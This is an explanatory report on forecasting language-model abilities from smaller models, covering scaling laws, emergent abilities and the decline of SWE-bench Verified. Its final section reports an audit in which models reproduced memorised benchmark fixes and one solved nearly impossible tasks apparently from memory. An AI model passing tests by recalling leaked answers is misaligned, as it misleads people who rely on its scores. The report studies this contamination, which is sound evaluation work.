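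They compared models trained on C4, a collection of English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes computer code. On CoQA, a test in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when the team measured validation loss on C4, because they scored higher at the same loss. When the team measured it on samples of 100 programming languages instead, the C4 models looked better. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models appeared far ahead when it was code.

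Neither the models nor their test scores had changed. The likely explanation is that the C4 models, which were trained on English web pages, are poor at predicting code, so measuring loss on code raises the loss of all of them. Their test scores then look high for their loss, but that loss is no longer a fair measure of what they learned.

The setup of the test can matter as much as the text. Lourie's team took ten tasks that a second group, led by Ian Magnusson, had also given to small models, and measured every model's loss on C4. On three of the tasks the trend looked different:

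| Task | Gadre's models | Magnusson's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | Clean, predictable improvement |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Visible trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Improvement | Improvement, with a different shape and amount of noise |

The BoolQ results differ because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of loss for the trend to show. The difference on CommonsenseQA is more troubling. The two groups used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer options, but these details all look minor. A forecaster who had seen only one group's chart would have had no reason to expect the other's.

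Lourie and colleagues caution that all their evidence comes from two projects, which may share unnoticed biases. They also call forecasts of task scores unreliable "under current practice" and think better methods might fix the problem, much as training neural networks was once notoriously difficult and later became routine.

Lourie and Cho took up that possibility a year later with colleagues at Meta. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that two models with equal loss have about equal abilities if they were trained on the same data. This would explain the CoQA reversal, which involved two different sets of training text. It also means a developer can use loss to compare two model designs, but not two training datasets.

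The later study also suggests that careless tuning hides a lot of regularity in small models. A developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With 4 combinations of settings tried at each model size, no scaling law for loss was visible, and an accurate one emerged only with 256. Good combinations were rarer for smaller models: about 8% of randomly chosen ones came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Some of the erratic curves in other studies may therefore reflect poor tuning of small models, although this experiment measured loss and not task scores.

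### Why wrong answers matter

On a multiple-choice test, the option with the highest probability usually counts as the model's answer, so a strong wrong option can beat the correct one. This is one cause of erratic scores, which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues studied in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 30%. If the other 70% is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 23.3% and the model gets the question right. If one wrong option gets 35% and the other two get 17.5% each, the model gets it wrong. The model would score 100% on a test of questions like the first and 0% on a test of questions like the second, although it gives the correct answer the same probability in both.

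More compute does not reliably make the correct answer the most probable option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as models grow. One plausible reason is that a better model assigns more probability to any sensible text, including the incorrect options. If the correct option rises from 10% to 30% while an incorrect one rises from 8% to 35%, the model starts getting the question wrong even though the probability of the right answer has tripled.

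The team measured this effect on five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the science test that Meta used for its Llama 3 forecast, the correlation between training compute and the logarithm of the correct answer's probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the team divided that probability by the total probability of all the listed options, only about 40% of questions passed the same threshold. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the share further.

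Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because the errors don't cancel. Moving probability from a weak wrong option to a strong one can turn a right answer into a wrong one, while moving it between weak options has no effect. Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with a smoother measure, an idea also central to the dispute over emergent abilities, isn't enough either. The Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities, tracked compute only slightly better because it also depends on the wrong options. The team suggests forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but has not shown that anyone can do this accurately.

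This account may also help explain the CommonsenseQA results, since a version with fewer options has fewer wrong answers to choose from. It can't explain every irregular curve, because tests in which the model writes its own answer have no listed wrong answers and can still be hard to forecast.

### Forecasting scores directly from compute

Some researchers skip the loss and fit task scores to compute. Owen did this in 2024 with many published models, but Gadre and colleagues point out that the study did not control for differences in design, training software and data. A team at Apple has since run a much more controlled test. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the number of tokens per parameter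 held at 20, they fitted a law with two constants for each benchmark:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are the constants. The formula closely resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, whereas Krajewski's team took the logarithm of the average, so the team's law predicts the score people normally quote.

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjust for guessing, so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. A model that scores 40% on a four-option test is 15 points above chance out of a possible 75, so Q is 0.20. If ten times the compute halves −ln(Q), then Q rises to the square root of 0.20, about 0.45, which is a test score of 59%.

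The team fitted the law to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to forecast the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and errors ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the six multiple-choice tests, errors ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points. So the wrong answer options do not prevent useful forecasts for models with modestly more compute, at least when one team trains all the models in the same way.

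The same paper casts doubt on the two-step method that Gadre's team and Meta used, which predicts loss first and then uses it to predict task performance. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first step growing in the second. A more flexible curve with six constants fitted the existing data better than the simple law did but forecast slightly worse, so a close fit to past results is weak evidence that a curve will extrapolate well.

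Krajewski's team also state when their law should fail. They used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and found that fits could be brittle below a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. When they trained a second set of models only on text from C4, scores on general knowledge still rose smoothly, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance at every amount of compute they tested.

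### The best score after further training

All these studies tested models straight after pre-training, but most people use models that have been trained further to follow instructions or solve problems. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what scores a developer could hope to reach after this further training. They collected scores for about 7,000 models, many of them adapted by different people from the same original. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. This score follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It starts low, climbs and then levels off.

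The near-best score after further training rises with compute much more consistently than the scores of the original models do. Before further training, a model with more compute quite often scores lower than one with less. A low score straight after pre-training may therefore be a poor guide to what a model could do with the right training afterwards.

To test whether the curve lasts, Zhang's team fitted it to models from one period and checked it against those released in the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, between 96% and 100% of the new models fell below the curve, where the target was 98%. A curve drawn far too high could also pass this test, because every model would fall below it. The team therefore also used a score that penalises distance from the data, and the same four benchmarks were stable on that too.

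Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the near-best score on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of these gains probably came from training models of that size on more text. But better methods raised the maths curve even at the same compute, so predictions from the older curve would have been far too low for later models.

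Zhang and colleagues tested the curve only at compute levels that the earlier models had already reached. Their result shows that a relation between compute and attainable score can stay stable for months on some tasks, but not that the curve can be extended to much larger models.

### Learned predictors and hints

Some of the newest methods use more information than a single loss value to make forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on records of 144 training runs. The network uses a model's task scores during the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, to forecast the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law, even though the standard law used the true future loss. It correctly predicted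 which of two training runs would end up better 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the standard law.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the early task scores. On nine of the ten main benchmarks, a version that used no loss data achieved more than half of the gain. The method can help a developer decide whether to stop a run that is going badly. But the developer has to pay for the first fifth of the large run before getting a forecast, so the method can't predict what a model will do before training begins.

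Another approach replaces accuracy with a measure that changes more smoothly, such as the loss on a task's correct answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that such task-specific losses require a fixed set of possible answers, and that forecasting them well doesn't show whether they track the performance people care about.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle the hardest case, in which small models score almost zero. They give the models help, for example by showing them the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. With enough help, even a weak model gets some problems right. The team then fits one S-shaped surface to accuracy as a function of both compute and help, and reads off the prediction for a large model with no help.

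The method works if a given amount of help raises scores as much as a fixed multiple of compute does. If a hint helps as much as a thousandfold increase in compute, a small model with the hint scores about the same as a model using a thousand times the compute without it. Researchers can then observe the upper part of the curve using far less compute. In the paper's charts, the multiple is roughly constant, though not for every family of models.

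On GSM8K, the team used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the score of a model trained with 10^23. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same small models came out 13 points too low. Across five families of models and three mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The error without hints is so high partly because scores near zero barely constrain the fitted curve. For one model that scored 12%, the standard forecast was close to 100%.

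This is the best evidence so far that small models contain information about abilities they barely show, which weakens the sceptics' argument that such abilities can't be forecast. But there are good reasons not to lean on it too heavily:

- The GSM8K forecast used a variant in which a stronger model influences each word of the answer, and a similar approach forecast poorly for the other four families.
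- The two simpler kinds of hint erred in opposite directions over long distances on GSM8K, so the accuracy of their average there owes something to cancellation.
- With one training run at most sizes instead of several, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.
- The team chose its formula after seeing how the large models behaved, whereas OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecast before GPT-4 had finished training.

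Hints also require problems with known, clearly explained solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such problems to become scarce as models improve, which would make the method hardest to use for the abilities forecasters most want to know about.

### When small models are a good guide

The studies used different tasks and measures of error, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Forecast | Distance beyond the fitted data | Error |
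| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | 20 times the compute | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Gadre and colleagues | Four single tasks | 20 times the compute | 2% to 82% of the error rate |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve single tasks | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 0.5 to 5.6 points |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | 66 single tasks | The last 80% of the same run | 2.0 points on average |
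| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K, with hints | 1,000 times the compute | Under 3 points |

Loss is the safest thing to forecast, and it is a good guide to ability as long as the training text stays the same. An average over many tasks is the next safest. A forecast for a single task deserves some trust if the small models already score clearly above chance, the training method is fixed, and the larger model has no more than about ten times the compute. For larger increases in compute, the GSM8K result is promising but needs repeating on other families of models.

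A developer who only wants to choose between two collections of training text may not need to fit a scaling curve. According to Lourie and colleagues, Magnusson's group found that picking the collection that did better at small scale worked at least as well as extrapolating.

These results count against the claim that loss is more or less irrelevant to users, since loss can closely predict average performance when models are trained on the same data. They also support the sceptics on a narrower point, that one can't tell from a smooth average which tasks a larger model will master. The evidence stops well short of today's largest systems. The biggest model in these small-to-large tests was trained with 10^23 operations, about 1/400 of the number Meta used for Llama 3, and had no further training after pre-training.

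## Arithmetic and other abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Abilities are hardest to forecast from small models when those models score at chance, because their scores show no trend to extrapolate. The best-known example is arithmetic, where GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest sizes. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect sudden changes in the models or the way people score them. If the scoring causes them, a better measure should make the ability predictable, but otherwise developers may get no warning before it appears.

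### The evidence for emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Many of its examples use few-shot prompting, in which the model reads a few solved examples and then answers a new question without further training. Several come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. One BIG-bench test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on this test until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much compute.

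| Ability | Model | Parameters at which scores rose | Training compute (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
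| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows that a flat line doesn't rule out later gains. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this task when given one solved example, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. They suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

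Two members of Wei's team sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They labelled 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On another 45, including sudoku and a set of Python programming challenges, no model beat chance. On the remaining 40, results were too noisy, got worse as models grew or fitted no category. The team found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were especially likely to show jumps. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks.

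The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, even though they had more parameters and compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have done better because its training text was better and its design splits numbers into single digits.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

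A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
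| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes three mistakes from an average answer but adds only 11 points to the score. Raising it from 80% to 99% removes about two more mistakes and adds about 80 points. Someone who sees only the scores would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

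A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. At 50% per token, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 200 questions it would get none right about four times out of five and appear to lack the ability completely.

If this account is right, the jump is predictable. The negative logarithm of the success rate equals the loss per token multiplied by the length of the answer, so when the loss per token follows a power law, the negative logarithm does too. OpenAI used a formula of this kind to forecast GPT-4's programming scores.

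Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea in three ways, starting with arithmetic. They gave GPT-3 and its instruction-following versions two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, and performance improved steadily with model size. With extra test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. But only four model sizes were available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a curve through them could miss a fairly sharp change.

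Next, the team surveyed BIG-bench. Of its 39 preferred scoring rules, at most five produced anything that looked like a jump. More than 92% of the jumps in a list Wei compiled by hand occurred under two rules, one that marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong and one that requires written text to match exactly. Both rules are common, so the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the smoothly improving tasks also used them. The team also found that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared under the smoother Brier score.

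Finally, the team deliberately produced jumps in image-processing models, where nobody had reported any. In one set of small networks that compressed and rebuilt photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted how many photographs each network rebuilt to within a strict error limit, a new ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same effect when they had to get several right in a row. These results prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every jump in language models.

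Chance could account for some of the rest. BIG-bench's roughly 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make about 88,000 combinations, and a few would probably seem to show sudden improvements even if none had occurred.

### What better scoring leaves unexplained

Wei's team had already considered the scoring rule. On three tasks with written answers, they still found jumps when they used measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer's wording with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that scores on these measures can also jump abruptly. For example, BLEU looks for matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero.

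Wei and colleagues also measured loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks. On all six, loss fell while the scores were still flat, which supports Schaeffer's explanation. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the scale where the scores began to rise sharply, so something besides the scoring seems to have changed.

GPT-3's published addition scores support the same conclusion. Under Schaeffer's formula, raising accuracy from 8% to 80% requires the loss per token to fall by a factor of 11, however long the answer is. The GPT-3 model that scored 80% had 13 times as many parameters as the one that scored 8%. Kaplan's scaling law predicts that this increase in size will reduce loss on ordinary text by only about 18%. The scoring rule can hide early progress on addition, but it doesn't explain why addition improved so much faster than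 text prediction in general.

Another weakness of the Brier score is that it can improve just because a model becomes less confident in its guesses. On a question with four options, a model that gives a wrong option 100% scores 2, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, where lower is better. A model with no ability at the task can therefore improve towards 0.75 without getting any better at it, so a smooth curve need not mean that the ability is growing.

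Many uses require the whole answer to be correct. An invoice is wrong if one digit of the total is wrong, and a program that exploits a security flaw either works or fails. That is why the 2026 jump in software exploitation drew attention even though models had been improving before it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want. A steep rise in fully correct answers can matter a great deal to users even when developers can predict it by tracking individual tokens.

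This weakens the sceptical argument based on sudden jumps, because Schaeffer's team found a smooth measure for long arithmetic answers, of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor thought would be hard to find. But according to Quanta Magazine, other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Later experiments have also found jumps that remain when the measure is changed.

### Thresholds in loss

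In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted task scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and used twelve tasks to test copies saved throughout training. Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss.

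On eight tasks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du's team also trained 28 smaller models, each on at most 500 billion tokens, and all stayed close to chance on these four tasks.

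To test whether right-or-wrong marking had caused the threshold, the team rescored the two exams using the probability of the correct answer, but the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but the models still did no better than one that gives every option 25%. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, likewise found that jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained when they scored by probability.

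These results are the best evidence against the claim that emergence is only a scoring effect. They also help with forecasting, because loss is predictable and researchers who know the threshold for a task can estimate how much compute it takes to reach it. But they can't find the threshold from models that all still score at chance. The figure of 2.2 also wouldn't carry over to models trained on other text. Du and colleagues caution that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

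### Two runs of the same model

Developers usually train one large model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models, 200 at each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task learnable, they had the models write answers backwards, with markers showing each digit's position. At many sizes, some models generalised well to the longer sums and others failed, with few in between.

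Once a network was big enough for some training runs to succeed, the share that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose the success rates at three sizes are 20%, 50% and 80%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 32% chance of seeing a jump at the second size and an equal chance of seeing it at the third. The developer may therefore see a sudden jump at a size determined by chance, even though the probability of success rises smoothly.

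The split does not come from counting only exact answers as correct. The two groups remained when Zhao's team instead scored answers on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

The team then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5, on MMLU. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained 80 copies on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored near zero because they couldn't produce an answer in the required format. With 10%, some still failed and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the copies learned the format. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned it reliably with only 10%. Training on more examples of a task can therefore make an ability appear sooner, much as using a larger model does.

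Zhao's experiment suggests that learning the multiple-choice format explains part of the jump on MMLU. Du's results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, rose smoothly from the start. Du and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions explains why the two tests gave different results.

General training loss formed a single smooth cluster across runs, so two models can have similar losses even though only one has learned a particular skill. A forecast for such a skill should give a probability of success as well as an expected score. Zhao's evidence comes from small networks and partly reset ones, and nobody has trained dozens of copies of a frontier model to see whether luck matters as much at that scale.

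Abrupt learning can also happen within a single training run. In grokking, a small network learns its training examples but stays near chance on new ones, then rapidly improves on the new ones long after it seemed to have finished learning. Its size and data stay the same throughout, so scale can't be the only source of sudden abilities. Researchers have mostly seen grokking on small artificial problems that networks train on repeatedly. Large language models usually train on far more text than they can memorise, but Du's team suggests that a model might master one pattern, such as addition, while still learning most of the rest.

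### How smooth loss can hide sudden skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. It assumes that predicting text requires a very large number of separate facts and skills, called quanta. In this account, a model either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills help with far more text than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

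In a hypothetical example, the most common skill helps with 61% of the text, the second with 15%, the third with 7%, and so on, with each share proportional to 1/k^2, where k is the skill's rank. The loss is 1 on text that calls for a skill the model lacks and 0 on the rest.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on text that needs skill 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.135 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.071 | 1 |
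| 16 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0 |

Each time the number of skills doubles, the average loss roughly halves, which is close to a power law. Skill 10 goes from absent to perfect between the second and third rows. Because only 0.6% of the text needs it, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.006, too little to notice on a loss chart. Real loss curves are much flatter than this one, but the same reasoning applies.

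Michaud's team built an artificial task that works this way. Each of its 500 subtasks was to determine whether a string of 100 binary digits had an odd or even number of ones at three particular positions. Some subtasks were much more common than others. As networks got larger or were trained on more data, they learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss followed a power law.

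Language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million individual tokens. Some predictions improved sharply at one model size, but most improved at several. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, each learned at a different scale. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both sharp and gradual curves would then fit it. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

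Even if the theory is right, a forecaster would need to know two things that the loss curve doesn't show: how often the training text requires a skill, and how many other, more useful skills the model will learn first.

### Curves with breaks

Another response is to use a formula that allows for sudden changes. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and colleagues join several power laws together. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the result looks like a line with one or more bends. With a single bend, the formula is:

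y = a + b × x^(−c) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−gf)

Here y is the error, x is compute, and a is the lowest error the model can reach. The constants b and c describe the curve before the bend, d is the compute at which it bends, g is how much steeper it becomes, and f is how gradual the change is. If small models are guessing, c is zero, so the curve starts flat.

The paper reports that this formula extrapolates accurately and that a few breaks are usually enough. The formula can help when the data include the start of a bend, or when a bend is so gradual that its effects appear early. For example, if f is 1 and g is 0.5, a model with one tenth of the compute at the break already has about 5% less error above the floor than the first power law predicts, a difference that careful measurements could detect.

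With a sharp bend, where f is 0.1, the difference at the same point is less than a billionth of a percent. Even at half the compute needed to reach the break, the difference is only 0.005%, far less than the variation between training runs. Scores below the break would look the same whether the break was just ahead or did not exist, so no curve-fitting method can find the break's position from those scores alone.

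A good fit is also less impressive because the formula can follow any smooth curve if it has enough segments. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes extrapolation with such formulas as inherently uncertain and criticises methods that give only one best-fitting curve. A range of possible curves reflects the uncertainty better, but when the data show no sign of a break, the width of that range depends mostly on the forecaster's prior assumptions about breaks.

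### Looking for early signs of an ability

If ordinary scores contain no warning, researchers can try to make small models reveal more. Snell and colleagues did this by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models beat chance at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, so the ability appears in weaker models. The forecast then has three steps:

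1. Take saved copies of a small model that still scores at chance and fine-tune them on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores start to rise, and fit a curve to how that threshold moves.
3. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the expected threshold without fine-tuning.

The team fitted the curve to copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the more advanced copies to see how early the method would have worked.

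| Method | Task | Furthest successful forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times the compute |
| Fine-tuning | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Fine-tuning | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Fine-tuning | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |
| Hints from a stronger model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,000 times |

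The fine-tuning figures may be generous, because a forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. By the Chinchilla formula, for a model trained with about 10^22 operations, a 0.1 change in loss corresponds to roughly a fivefold change in compute. The permitted error was therefore about as large as the distance the team was trying to forecast, although many of the forecasts made with all the saved copies came much closer.

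Snell and colleagues also estimated that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, to start making progress on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest Llama 2 model that Meta released solved only 0.16% of the problems. It has 70 billion parameters, so nobody can check the estimate.

In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues tested hints that allow forecasts across a much larger gap in compute. Without help, their models scored near zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about 10^22 operations. When the team showed them worked solutions with half the words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. The team could therefore see differences between models trained with a thousandth of the compute at which unaided scores began to rise. When a stronger model guided the answers,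 the forecast error stayed below 7 points even when the largest model used to make the forecast had only 0.03% of the target model's compute.

Fine-tuning predicts when scores will start to rise, whereas hints predict the score itself. A laboratory that used either method to watch for a dangerous ability would also need to know how often it predicts one that never appears, and there is little evidence about this. Snell's team tested its method on four abilities that larger models were already known to have, and van Adrichem's main results leave out cases in which every model scored zero without hints.

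## SWE-bench Verified: how a benchmark stops measuring ability

The forecasts described so far all predict test scores, and they are useful only if the score keeps measuring the same ability as models improve. SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of AI programming for about a year and a half, is the best-documented case of a test whose score stopped doing so. OpenAI released it in August 2024, but in February 2026 stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

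### What a model has to do

In each of the 500 tasks, a model receives a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before a programmer addressed it. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check the result. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already passed and check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

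The tasks come from SWE-bench, an older and larger collection in which many descriptions were vague and some tests rejected good fixes. OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software problems.

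The developers rated about 90% of the tasks as less than an hour's work for an engineer who knew the code, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain thought near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects by themselves, which is a much narrower ability than doing a software engineer's job.

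Scores rose quickly. GPT-4o solved about 33% of the tasks in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 70% in early 2025. The record then went from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* results page from Vals AI, a testing company.

Part of that rise came from better scaffolds, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and edit code. Brand and Denain reported that one version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% with those DeepSeek used. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. A chart that mixes results from before and after such a change shows a jump caused by the scaffold, not the models.

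### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark: many tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen some of the tasks in training.

To check the tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

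| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Tests demand details that the description never mentions | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task from Pylint, a code-checking tool, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The tests check all three fixes, but the description covers only one of the bugs.

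The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, which would be more likely to have faulty tests. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks it didn't cover may contain more.

OpenAI tested three models for contamination, meaning test material in a model's training data, by having GPT-5 prompt them. GPT-5 received each task's description, official fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. Separate judge models rated the answers and checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the information in its prompts. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced official fixes or exact details of some tasks. Gemini reproduced a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

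This evidence is convincing on whether contamination exists but much weaker on how much it matters. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds to a score. Its most suggestive finding is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. On one Django task, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which later version of Django had introduced it.

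### Estimates that don't agree

Epoch AI had examined the same benchmark eight months earlier and reached a milder verdict. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, repeats that estimate but also carries the label "Flawed".

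METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found an even lower rate. It asked maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests. The changes covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one of those tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be close to 20%. METR's rate is also for valid code being rejected, not for tests being unfair, and the code an unfair test rejects may also be wrong.

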